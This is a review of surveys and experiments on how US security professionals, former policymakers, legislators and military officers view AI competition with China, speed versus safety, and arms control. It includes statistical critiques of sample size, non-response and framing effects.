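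The respondents also seem to regard losing control of AI as much more likely than a catastrophe. Eighty-seven percent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 10% or higher, but only 26% put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 that high. So around 60% must have put loss of control at 10% or higher and catastrophe below 10%. A warning that AI could escape human control may therefore alarm them less than campaigners expect.

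IST's publicity overstated the result on loss of control. At the launch, according to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate of the probability was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%.

### Speed or safety

IST's leaders also write that the respondents' preferred balance between speed and safety is "tilted toward caution". The tilt is slight.

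| Preferred balance | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise speed | 2% |
| Lean toward speed | 27% |
| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean toward safety | 20% |
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12% |

Of the security professionals surveyed, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed, a difference of three or four people. The standard error of that gap is about 7 percentage points, so the sample is not good evidence that security professionals as a whole lean either way. The difference is clearer among respondents with strong preferences, of whom about 13 favoured safety and only two favoured speed.

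Among those who picked a side, about 52% chose safety. In the public trade-off polls compared earlier, the cautious share ranged from 57% to 91%. Security professionals may be less cautious than the public, but the comparison is loose because IST offered a "balanced" answer, which most of the public polls lacked. Many people who chose it might have picked "careful" if forced to choose.

The order of the questions may have increased support for safety. All respondents answered sections on AI's risks, including catastrophe, and on warfare before the question on speed and safety. Those sections also covered AI's opportunities, but they probably left its dangers fresh in people's minds. IST could have tested this effect by asking a random half of respondents about speed and safety first.

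Only 10% of respondents said developers should prioritise highly autonomous, general-purpose AI, the kind that leading companies are racing to build. Twenty-eight percent preferred general-purpose systems with little autonomy, another 28% preferred highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose, and 22% preferred narrow systems with little autonomy. A security professional could therefore want the United States to lead in military or cyber AI and still oppose a race to superintelligence.

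### Rivals and agreements

Sixty-one percent thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were opposed and 17% were uncertain. Fourteen people gave other answers, most of which amounted to conditional support. Some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such an agreement, and others wanted non-binding norms first.

Fewer respondents (44%) considered international coordination an effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe, the lowest figure for any approach. Testing and evaluation ranked highest, at 79% in one part of the report and 74% in another. The two figures may differ because one leaves out people who were unsure. At least 17% of respondents must have supported arms control agreements without rating international coordination as effective. These views are compatible, because a ban on certain weapons is easier to imagine than worldwide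 control of AI research, and people can think an agreement is worth attempting even if it will probably fail.

A majority of respondents (54%) expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to lower the risk. Among diplomatic problems, respondents worried most about the lack of international norms for military AI, which more than a third found extremely concerning.

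Respondents were seriously worried about losing the lead to a rival, but this was not their main concern. Among the risks of bringing AI into the military, they ranked highest the risk that AI would speed up operations beyond what human commanders can handle. Autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation came second, and rivals' AI eroding American technological superiority came third. On national security more broadly, 72% put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats. Adversaries could misuse AI in these ways without being ahead of the United States.

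Support for limits was strongest on nuclear weapons, with 96% agreeing that only humans should decide to use them. In an optional section, 42 respondents, mostly defence and weapons specialists, considered how arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems. Seventy-two percent supported confidence-building measures, which are steps that rivals take to reassure each other, and 62% supported bans on specific uses. Only 5% wanted to keep AI out of arms control.

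In their written answers, some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others would move money into arms control even if that meant less raw capability. One of the latter wrote that "preventing a conflict is orders of magnitude cheaper than fighting one". A third view was that competition at the frontier may matter less than whose AI models other countries adopt. None of the reported questions asked about a joint slowdown with China or a general treaty on advanced AI, so the survey does not answer the most important question about cooperation, which is whether respondents would support either one.

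### Policymakers see more of a threat from China than the public does

Unlike IST, Lin and Ralston (2026) surveyed ordinary citizens too, asking 1,270 foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public the same questions in December 2022 for *The Elusive Consensus*. The experts included think-tank researchers, academics and 255 people who had held posts at assistant director level or above under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term.

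The survey was about China's Belt and Road Initiative, not AI. The initiative is a programme of ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, which some American analysts also see as a route to military access. Respondents rated, from 0 to 6, how far they agreed that "The Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) is a threat to US national interest".

Policymakers felt more threatened than every other group, by 0.82 to 1.07 points. The averages for the public, academics and think-tank researchers were all much closer to neutral. These differences are too large to be due to chance in samples of this size.

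Many ordinary people may have given middling answers because they had never heard of the initiative, but academics and think-tank researchers, who presumably had, gave middling answers too. Holding office may make people more alert to threats because they see secret intelligence or are responsible for what goes wrong. Or people who already worry about foreign threats may be more likely to seek such jobs.

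Republicans felt more threatened than Democrats in every group, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among policymakers. If the policymaker sample had a larger share of Republicans than the public sample, that would have raised the policymakers' average, but it is unlikely to account for the whole elite-public gap. Even if the Republican share were 30 percentage points higher, a party difference of 1.05 would add only about 0.3 points.

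Because policymakers' views of China differ widely by party, a change of administration could alter official views more than public opinion would suggest. Among think-tank researchers, security specialists felt about 0.5 points more threatened than others, while East Asia experts felt 0.3 to 0.4 points less threatened than other experts.

If the same gap exists for AI, policymakers already believe more strongly than the public that China is a threat, so a warning about China could have less effect on them. But a person can see Chinese ports as a threat without worrying about Chinese AI, or the reverse. The survey is also four years old, and American views of both may have changed since.

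### What China could say to reassure them

Lin and Ralston also ran an experiment on messages from Beijing. Everyone read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the initiative in Africa overstated. A control group read no more than that. Each of the others read one of three reasons, chosen at random:

- China was taking active steps to waive and restructure African countries' debts, which costs it money.
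- The initiative created growth that would benefit Africa and also the United States, if it chose to join in.
- The initiative resembled American investment in Africa, so it was only fair to allow it.

None of these reassured policymakers. News of debt relief made think-tank researchers feel about 0.5 points less threatened, but the appeal to fairness made both policymakers and the public feel about 0.23 points more threatened. Lin and Ralston suggest that people who don't see China as an equal may hear a demand for equal treatment as a challenge to American primacy.

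The failure to reassure policymakers is weak evidence that nothing could. If Lin and Ralston divided the 255 policymakers evenly, each group had about 64 people, and the smallest effect they could reliably detect was

$$2.8 \times \sigma \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{64}} \approx 0.5\sigma$$

If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect among policymakers is about 0.74 points. Debt relief could therefore have reassured policymakers as much as it did think-tank researchers, and the experiment might still have missed it. The backlash among policymakers is also in doubt because the groups were small. On the same assumption, a rise of 0.23 points is less than one standard error for policymakers but more than two for the much larger public sample.

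The message about mutual benefit made Republican experts, security specialists and East Asia specialists feel roughly half a point less threatened. This is encouraging because security and East Asia specialists disagree about how dangerous China is. But Lin and Ralston tested three messages on many subgroups, so some apparent effects would turn up by chance.

The experiment suggests that, for AI, a rival's stated intentions could matter as well as how advanced its technology is. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma depends on each side believing that the other will hold back. A Chinese offer to open its data centres to inspectors would be a costly signal, broadly like debt relief, but a complaint about American double standards might backfire. No one seems to have tested either on officials.

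### Local officials and state legislators

Local US officials became more supportive of AI regulation after the release of ChatGPT. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

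Their expectations of AI's specific effects by 2050, such as on jobs or war, didn't change significantly over the same year, though they became more pessimistic about its overall effect by 2100. So policy views can shift substantially with little visible change in the specific harms people expect. Hatz and colleagues surveyed different people each year and can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT for the changes.

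Across both years, 56% of the officials expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely, and 24% answered "don't know". A similar share of IST's respondents (54%) expected AI to raise the risk of US-China escalation, though the two groups have little in common. The officials' survey question closest to support for racing asked whether federal subsidies for making computer chips and advanced AI hardware in the United States would be beneficial. Republican officials were less supportive than Democratic officials. In Pew's 2026 survey of the public, however, Republicans cared more than Democrats about American leadership in AI, so support for American leadership doesn't always come with support for subsidies.

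State legislators had more to do with AI policy, but far fewer of them answered. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Legislators, or staff on their behalf, replied from 129 offices in 44 states. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

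The parties disagreed sharply about autonomous weapons. After reading that such weapons "could improve our national security" but that some people feared a "reckless arms race", 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

Democrats were also more willing to listen to international bodies such as the United Nations on AI policy. This suggests the parties may differ on cooperation, but it is much weaker evidence than a direct question about an agreement with China would provide.

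### Who agrees to take part

| Survey | Who answered | How researchers reached them | Influence on international AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | 111 security professionals | Contacts and referrals; 111 of 350 invited | Some, but many have left government |
| Lin and Ralston, fielded 2022 | 255 former policymakers, plus other experts and the public | An academic survey programme for foreign policy experts | Held relevant posts under earlier presidents |
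| Hatz and colleagues, fielded 2022 and 2023 | 1,028 local elected officials | Random samples of officials | Almost none; 57% doubted they would make any AI decisions soon |
| Jacobson and colleagues, fielded 2021–22 | 129 state legislative offices | Email to 7,355 legislators; about 2% replied | Little; states can regulate companies but not make treaties |

The surveys with the best sampling reached the people least involved in decisions about China. Even a randomly selected sample can be biased, because officials who find AI interesting or alarming are probably more likely to respond.

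Non-response could easily change IST's main results. About 68 of its 111 respondents supported arms control for AI weapons. If only 40% of the 239 people who didn't take part would have agreed, support among all 350 would be 47%, not 61%. IST's contacts are also unlikely to be typical of the security establishment. A larger sample from the same networks would have the same bias, although the foreword describes the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased in either direction".

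Republicans made up 65% of Jacobson and colleagues' sample but 54% of all state legislators. Weighting the responses by party would raise the share who thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits from about 40% to 45%. The sample may also differ from other legislators in its interest in AI, but weighting cannot correct for that because interest was not measured. Since 98% of legislators are not in the sample, this difference could matter more than party.

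Another reason for caution about IST's survey is that its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Mauro reports that the institute's representative at the launch urged detailed talks with China. IST states that its authors alone are responsible for the analysis. The sponsor's views are unlikely to have dictated the results, since a group campaigning for caution would not have hoped for a near-tie between speed and safety. Sponsorship could still have affected which questions IST asked, who agreed to answer and which findings IST put first.

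### Private views and official positions

Officials' private preferences may differ from their institutions' actions. In January 2026 the Pentagon's AI strategy said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Only 2% of IST's respondents, many of whom had worked at the Pentagon, strongly prioritised speed. The two don't strictly conflict, because the strategy concerns military use of AI and the survey question was about AI development more widely. But a Pentagon official who would rather go slower still has to carry out the strategy.

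IST promised respondents confidentiality, which should have made them franker, though the effect may have been weaker for the 16 who were interviewed. Franker answers don't necessarily predict behaviour better, because people in office are accountable to superiors, voters and party leaders, and may feel professional pressure to sound hawkish. They can also favour an agreement in a survey without having to defend its terms.

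Jacobson and colleagues could compare legislators' general opinions with actual votes, which is rare, because they also followed AI bills through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. In their survey, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the view that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. Yet in 2021, Colorado's legislature passed a bill against discrimination in insurers' use of AI on a party-line vote. A year later, restrictions on facial recognition won some Republican support there. Security professionals' support for arms control could split in the same way once a draft agreement specified which weapons to give up and how Chinese inspectors would verify compliance.

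## Experiments on legislators, officers and foreign policy professionals

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned officials to see AI framed as an arms race or as a shared danger and then asked them about racing or cooperation. The closest randomised studies each lack part of that design. State legislators received emails that framed AI in different ways, but the researchers recorded their clicks, not their opinions. In other studies, foreign policy professionals gave opinions on China, military officers rated AI systems and security experts played through a crisis with China, but the researchers didn't vary the frame.

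### Emails to state legislators

In a field experiment, Schiff and Schiff (2023), *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, found that state legislators paid as much attention to emails about the ethics of AI as to emails about technological competition. The experiment measured legislators' behavior in ordinary life rather than their answers to a survey.

In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices and invite them to a webinar on AI policy. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails differed in two ways:

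- The content was a story about AI, expert information about AI, or only some background on the think tank. Offices that received only the background were the control group.
- The frame emphasised either technological competition or AI's ethical implications.

An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Engagement was 28% higher among offices that received expert information than in the control group, and 34% higher among those that received a story. These are relative increases, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, the rates in the other two groups would be 12.8% and 13.4%.

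The competition emails did mention international rivalry. In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff say the frame covers AI's economic and geopolitical implications, and they give growing competition between the United States and China as an example of a story. The frame therefore overlaps with the arms-race frame, but it also includes ordinary economic arguments. Their example of an ethical story is the arrest of an innocent man, Robert Williams, because of a facial recognition error.

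Legislators in both parties engaged equally with the two frames. This is some evidence against the idea that politicians notice AI only when somebody mentions China. But Samm Sacks's remark about the power of the word "China" was about Washington, and getting a policy adopted takes much more than attention.

The equal response also does not rule out a modest difference between the frames. If 10% of offices engaged, an experiment with about 3,650 offices per frame could reliably detect a gap of about 2 percentage points, so it could have missed one frame attracting a tenth more engagement than the other. The stories also differed in more than their frame. The ethical story had a sympathetic character, a wrongly arrested man, while the story about two governments may not have had one. Two equally dull stories, one about ethics and one about China, might have produced different results.

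The experiment used six emails, which combined three kinds of content with two frames, competition and ethics. Because every email used one of these frames, the experiment can compare the two, but it can't show whether either attracts more attention than a neutral description of AI.

The biggest limitation is that a click does not necessarily show support. A legislator might click on a story about China because they want more money for AI, because a race frightens them or because they plan to argue against it. In many offices the person who clicked was probably an aide. Schiff and Schiff write in their blog post that stories are "just as persuasive" as expert information, but they measured interest and did not ask legislators whether they had changed their minds.

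Unlike surveys of officials, the experiment has findings that cover nearly every state legislator in the country, because an office that ignores the email still provides a result. When Jacobson and colleagues emailed a survey to state legislators at about the same time, only about 2% replied. A future experiment could keep this coverage and measure support by inviting offices to sign a letter, either for more AI funding or for safety talks with China.

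Legislators' interest in such emails may also have changed since 2021. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which suggests that novelty was part of the appeal. Offices in better-resourced legislatures also engaged more.

### Pressure to sound hawkish

Talk of a race could change what professionals say about China but not what they think, if they believe their field rewards a hard line. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) tested whether American foreign policy professionals sound more hawkish when they are not anonymous.

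Between August and October 2023, the researchers emailed 7,841 people listed on the websites of 102 think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and 495 took the survey. Two thirds of respondents worked for a think tank or a similar organisation. Only 15 worked for the US government, although 43% had some government experience. The results therefore mostly describe people who advise decision-makers.

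Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that their answers were anonymous. The other half had to enter their names and read that researchers at Princeton University and the Carter Center could see their answers. Everyone then answered questions about China, including how favourably they saw it, whether it was an enemy and which policies the United States should adopt.

Across the whole sample, having to give a name had no significant effect on how warmly people felt about China or on an index of support for confrontational policies. It may have made people more likely to call China an enemy, with an estimated effect of 0.268 points. Cerny and Truex report a 95% confidence interval of −0.036 to 0.500, which includes zero, but the minus sign is probably a misprint, because the estimate should lie in the middle of the interval and does so only if the lower end is +0.036. In that case,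 the effect would be significant at the usual 5% level, but not after a Bonferroni correction for the three main outcomes.

The treatment was mild, so the overall result doesn't show that professional pressure is harmless. People who worry about their careers care what bosses, funders and future employers in government think, and none of them would see these answers. Cerny and Truex also acknowledge that their institutions have a liberal reputation and that they themselves are publicly associated with less confrontational views on China. A participant who wanted to impress them might therefore have sounded less hawkish rather than more.

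### Why the result for pressured people is weaker

At the end of the survey, 108 participants said that they or their colleagues had experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy. This group did seem to react to losing their anonymity. Those who gave their names were more likely to call China an enemy, to want rapid action to contain it and to favour defending Taiwan. The differences were roughly a quarter to half a point on five-point scales.

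This fits the theory well, but 108 people are too few to test it. If half of them gave their names, each group had 54 people, and the smallest effect the comparison could reliably detect was

$$2.8 \times \sigma \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{54}} \approx 0.54\sigma$$

or about 0.6 points if answers have a standard deviation of 1.1. The reported effects are smaller than that, so the ones that reached statistical significance probably overstate the truth. Cerny and Truex also describe the analysis of this group as exploratory. They had planned to look for a stronger effect among junior professionals and didn't find one. If anything, senior people reacted more.

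Another problem is that participants answered the question about pressure after half of them had given their names. Those who had done so may have been less willing to admit that colleagues pressure them, so the named and anonymous participants who reported pressure might differ in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

Some people also quit when the survey asked for their name. The anonymous group ended with 273 people, which leaves 222 in the named group. Cerny and Truex report that people with more favourable views of China were the ones who tended to drop out, and argue that this biases the estimated effects towards zero. That makes sense if the people who left were also the ones who would have changed their answers most. But losing doves also makes the named group look more hawkish even if nobody changes an answer. Suppose the groups began equal in size and the 51 missing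 people would have scored one point lower than those who stayed. Their absence alone would raise the named group's average by

$$\frac{51}{273} \times 1 \approx 0.19 \text{ points}$$

which is a large part of the estimated effect on calling China an enemy. Cerny and Truex ran checks for this kind of imbalance, but statistical adjustments can't fully replace the opinions of people who left.

### Discourse mirroring

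The interviews are better evidence of how pressure works. Cerny and Truex spoke to 55 professionals and found that outright censorship was unusual. More often, people with moderate views presented their ideas in "the prevailing language of threat" to make them more persuasive, which Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring. Someone who wants more diplomacy might first say that China is a serious challenge and that American security comes first, then make the case for talks. One interviewee compared this to acknowledging a spouse's complaint in an argument before making your own point.

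Speakers who use discourse mirroring still recommend what they believe in, and may sincerely think that China is a challenge, so mirroring differs from lying about one's views. But listeners who hear mostly the opening lines will overestimate how hawkish the speaker is. Another interviewee called the result "hawkflation" and guessed that colleagues exaggerate their general hawkishness by about two points out of ten, but misrepresent their views on specific issues less.

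Of 75 examples that survey participants described, 60 involved pressure to be more critical of China. The hawks whom Cerny and Truex interviewed didn't report having to use dovish language. A few participants described the opposite pressure, for example in global development, where colleagues expected them to support cooperation.

Participants who answered anonymously were less hawkish than Washington's reputation suggests. After weighting for party, age and gender, 78% of them agreed that the United States should cooperate with China on issues of shared concern, and 34% agreed that it must act rapidly to contain China. The cooperation statement is easy to accept because it mentions no downside and doesn't mention AI. Still, Cerny and Truex suspect that many professionals overestimate how hawkish their colleagues are because they hear only what those colleagues say in public.

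If AI specialists do the same, a race frame in a speech or memo is weak evidence that the writer wants to race. Someone who favours safety testing might say that tests will help America beat China, and someone who wants an agreement with Beijing might call it a way to slow a dangerous rival. Counting race language in policy documents would then overstate their writers' support for racing. The language could still do harm, because readers may believe it.

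Discourse mirroring also complicates future framing experiments on officials. After reading about an AI race, officials might describe their views in tougher words but recommend the same policies. Researchers would need to ask about specific choices, such as whether to share safety research with Chinese laboratories, and keep the answers private.

### What makes officers trust military AI

Senior US officers' trust in a military AI system doesn't seem to depend on whether China or Russia has it too. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, tested this in an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where the military educates many of its future generals and admirals. In *Trust but Verify*, an earlier Modern War Institute article on the same survey, Lushenko says the sample was nearly 100 officers and doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

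Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system and rated their trust in each system from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied nine features, including the system's accuracy, how many civilians it killed, who regulated it and which other country had adopted it.

The method can separate the features because the computer sets each one independently. Suppose officers rate 270 systems under international regulation and 270 under no regulation. On average, both sets should have the same mix of other features, such as accuracy and deadliness, so the difference between their average ratings estimates the effect of regulation. Because each officer gives nine ratings, researchers also learn more from a small sample than they would by asking each person one question.

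The table shows the main estimates on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). A change of 0.1 equals 0.4 points on the original five-point scale.

| Feature of the AI system | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest number instead of lowest | −0.31 |
| Accuracy | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
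| Human control | Fully autonomous instead of partly | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Gathering intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Another country that has it | China, Russia or others instead of Saudi Arabia | No significant change |

Lushenko presents these results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. The scenarios support that only indirectly, because they described a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology, with details such as air strikes and soldiers saved. *Trust but Verify* describes the same survey as about AI on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war. That may be true, but a general deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice on starting a war faces different risks from an officer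 using AI to find a target.

### Whether the officers' answers say anything about racing

Officers did not trust an AI system more when America's adversaries also used it, though Lushenko had expected them to. A few wrote that adversaries' use of the system made them less confident in it. One pointed out that if China had adopted the technology, it might also have developed ways to defeat it.

This null result is weak evidence about support for racing, because trust meant expecting the technology to work reliably. An officer who doubts that a system will work against a Chinese army that understands it could therefore want the United States to build a better one quickly. *AI on the Battlefield?*, which did find an effect of news about foreign programmes, measured support for developing the weapons instead.

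Every scenario also placed the United States in a war against "a peer adversary", so every officer read about a rival, much as everyone in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment had read about an arms race. Learning that China also has the technology may have little further effect on an officer who is already imagining a war with a country like China.

The comparison between countries was imprecise as well. About 800 ratings divided among six countries gives about 133 for each. The confidence intervals that Lushenko reports imply a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a comparison between two countries could reliably detect only a change of

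$$2.8 \times 0.25 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{133}} \approx 0.09$$

That is as large as the effect of international regulation. The experiment probably would not have detected an effect half that size from a rival's adoption.

The result for regulation is more relevant to cooperation. Officers trusted AI more under international regulation than under none, so they apparently didn't see international rules mainly as a handicap. They also trusted unregulated systems less even when China or Russia had the technology, according to the Modern War Institute. If they believed a rival's progress makes rules too risky, regulation should have mattered less to them in those scenarios.

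But international regulation had no clear advantage over American regulation, with average trust at 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under US rules. The officers seem to want military AI regulated but to have little preference about who regulates it. The scenarios left out whether the enemy followed the same rules and whether the rules slowed American development. An officer who trusts a well-regulated system more might still oppose a treaty that limits how many such systems the United States can have.

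A similar experiment on national lawmakers may be forthcoming. Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists 2025 talks on a conjoint experiment about AI governance in South Korea's National Assembly, and a related paper on legislative staff and policy experts that is under review. Unlike American state legislators, members of the National Assembly vote on treaties.

### A crisis game with security experts

Games can come closer to real decisions than surveys, because players have to argue with teammates and agree on a course of action. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia and divided them into 48 teams. Each team played advisers on the US National Security Council during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan.

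In the first move, the teams recommended how to respond to Chinese militia boats surrounding an American aircraft carrier group, and when the Navy could use a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Some teams then learned that China wanted to escalate, and others that it wanted to maintain the status quo.

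China's posture affected what the teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no significant effect. This fits Katzke and Futerman's idea of a trust dilemma and suggests that a briefing about Beijing's intentions could matter more to officials than one about the technology. But the players were reacting to China's behaviour in a military crisis, which is a much stronger signal than a speech that calls AI development a race. The players also did not have to decide whether to build AI faster.

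The null results for the AI weapon are also weak evidence. Each team made one joint decision, so the 214 participants produced only 48 independent results. With 24 teams in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more in a choice that split the teams evenly.

Researchers could use a similar game to test AI frames. Half of the teams could read a briefing that describes AI as a race, and the other half one that describes it as a shared danger. Researchers could then compare how often each group recommends a crash programme or contacting the Chinese government. To detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the game would need about 98 teams per briefing, or almost 900 experts in total if the teams were the same size.

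Language models could play the game far more cheaply than people, but Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were poor substitutes for the human teams. Depending on the model, the simulated teams roughly matched how often human teams chose an action in only 9 to 16 of 21 cases. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' decisions. Newer models may imitate people better, but researchers would still have to compare their answers with those of real officials before using them to predict how officials would react to a frame.

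## How far results from ordinary respondents apply to decision-makers

An experiment on citizens can help predict policy in two ways. Decision-makers may react to a frame as citizens do, in which case citizens could be studied in their place at lower cost. Even if decision-makers react differently, they may have to take account of what voters want. Either can be true without the other. A minister who is unmoved by talk of an AI race might fund one because voters demand it, and an official who reacts exactly as voters do might face little pressure from them because few have heard of the official's agency.

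### A gap in views is not a gap in reactions

Officials can disagree with citizens about AI and still react to a message the same way. The averages below are invented. They show support for racing on a scale from 1 to 5 after people read either a neutral text or a text about an AI race.

| Invented example | Neutral text | Race text | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
| Officials, version A | 3.8 | 4.0 | +0.2 |
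| Officials, version B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Officials, version C | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

In version A, officials are much keener on racing than citizens are, yet the experiment on citizens predicts their reaction perfectly. In version C, an opinion survey would find no gap at all, but the experiment on citizens would miss more than half of the officials' reaction. The gap in reactions is

$$(\text{officials}_{\text{race}} - \text{officials}_{\text{neutral}}) - (\text{citizens}_{\text{race}} - \text{citizens}_{\text{neutral}})$$

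which is 0 in version A, −0.2 in version B and +0.3 in version C. Only an experiment on both groups can measure it. Lin and Ralston's finding that policymakers saw China's Belt and Road Initiative as more of a threat than the public did is a gap in views, and the IST survey of security professionals likewise measured only views.

### What paired experiments found

In a 2022 review, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies that each ran the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary people. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the studies provided 162 pairs of treatment effects to compare. Elites and the public reacted significantly differently in 39 pairs (24%), or in 19 (12%) after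 a correction for the number of tests.

Kertzer also compared the views of 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public who answered the same questions in American foreign policy surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic characteristics. Much of the gap in views therefore seems to come from the kind of people who become foreign policy leaders, rather than from what they learn in the job.

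A high correlation means that the policies most popular with leaders are also the most popular with the public, but the two groups may still disagree about how much to support each one. Even if leaders were 20 points more favourable to every policy, the correlation would still be perfect.

The 12% figure has a bigger problem, which is that a study can easily fail to detect a real gap in reactions. Suppose each group in a study has 50 officials or 500 citizens, and officials react 0.2 standard deviations less than citizens do. The standard error of that gap is

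$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{50} + \frac{2}{500}} \approx 0.21$$

standard deviations, so the study would find a significant difference only about 16% of the time. A gap of 0.2 is larger than the whole effect of Zhang and Dafoe's war-risk article. Kertzer's results are therefore good evidence that elites don't usually react in some wildly different way, but they can't rule out the modest gaps that would matter for AI messages.

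Guntermann and Lenz found another reason for caution. The share of significant gaps rose to 23% when they combined similar effects from the same study and dropped 23 treatment effects that were placebos, were not political or only checked whether people had understood the text. They also found that few of the treatments had worked on anyone.

| Treatment effects compared | Significant gaps after correction |
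|---|---|
| All of Kertzer's pairs | 19 of 162 (12%) |
| After exclusions and combining similar effects | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Leaving out well-established psychological biases | 20 of 66 (30%) |
| Only treatments that significantly moved the public | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Only treatments that significantly moved the elite | 19 of 30 (63%) |

If a text moves neither citizens nor officials, their reactions will match, but that doesn't show how the two groups would react to a more effective text. The 43% is probably the most relevant figure for someone who has found a message that works on citizens and wants to know whether it will work on officials, but it rests on only 28 treatments. The 63% is probably too high, because selecting significant results from small elite samples favors effects that chance has exaggerated.

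Two other results favour Kertzer's conclusion. Several of the most precise studies found gaps between elites and the public that were close to zero. Guntermann and Lenz also compared elite and public answers in the control groups, on subjects that went beyond foreign policy, and found a correlation of 0.87 even without adjusting for demographics.

These figures don't show which group reacted more, because the comparisons leave out the direction of the gap. So a researcher who expects officials to differ from citizens can't tell from them whether to adjust a citizen result up or down.

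### Why officials might react differently

Officials usually know more than citizens about foreign policy, so they have less to learn from a short text. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (2020) raises this possibility for endorsements by international organisations. If people rely on an endorsement to learn whether a military mission is sensible, it may have a weaker effect on elites, who can judge the mission for themselves.

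The evidence is mixed on whether elites respond as the public does. Coppock and colleagues' opinion pieces moved elites about half as much as they moved ordinary participants. But in a paired experiment about sending American troops to stop an invasion in Africa, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*) found that NATO's support for the mission affected foreign policy elites and the public about equally.

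Experts may respond differently from ordinary respondents mainly when they have already heard the message. Think-tank scholars have heard the case for a flat tax many times, but NATO's opinion of a hypothetical war was new to everyone. If this is right, general talk of an AI race should have little effect on officials who work on China, while a report that a Chinese laboratory had made a specific breakthrough could affect them as much as anyone.

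An official who has read classified intelligence on Chinese AI might dismiss an alarming article as exaggerated, or might know that the truth is worse. An official's institutional role also affects how they respond. A Pentagon planner who reads about a rival's progress may think of programmes to fund, while an arms control negotiator may think of terms to demand.

Accountability is harder to study because survey respondents face no consequences for their answers. Cerny and Truex's experiment created a mild form of accountability by requiring some foreign policy professionals to give their names. Officials also have to persuade colleagues, lawyers and budget offices, so even a perfect experiment on individual officials wouldn't show how a government reacts.

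Researchers can test some of these explanations without recruiting officials. They could give half of a citizen sample a detailed briefing on Chinese and American AI before the race text, and tell a random half of the whole sample that they will have to defend their answers to a panel. If the briefing shrinks the effect of the race text, knowledge is a plausible reason for officials to react less. Accountability is also a plausible reason if the effect is smaller among respondents who expect to defend their answers.

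### Do legislators follow public opinion?

Even if a frame doesn't influence officials directly, its effect on voters may influence them indirectly. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested this on current and former members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. In the scenario, given in the study's *Supplementary Information*, ten armed terrorists come through a tunnel from Lebanon, some escape back, and the government considers attacking their bases. The security establishment is divided over whether to attack.

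Half of the legislators read that the public strongly supported an attack, and the other half read that it strongly opposed one. In each version, more than 75% of voters held the stated view, and citizens were demonstrating and writing to their representatives. Support for the attack was 16 percentage points higher among legislators who read that the public was in favour. Participants also expected a government that defied public opinion to suffer serious political damage.

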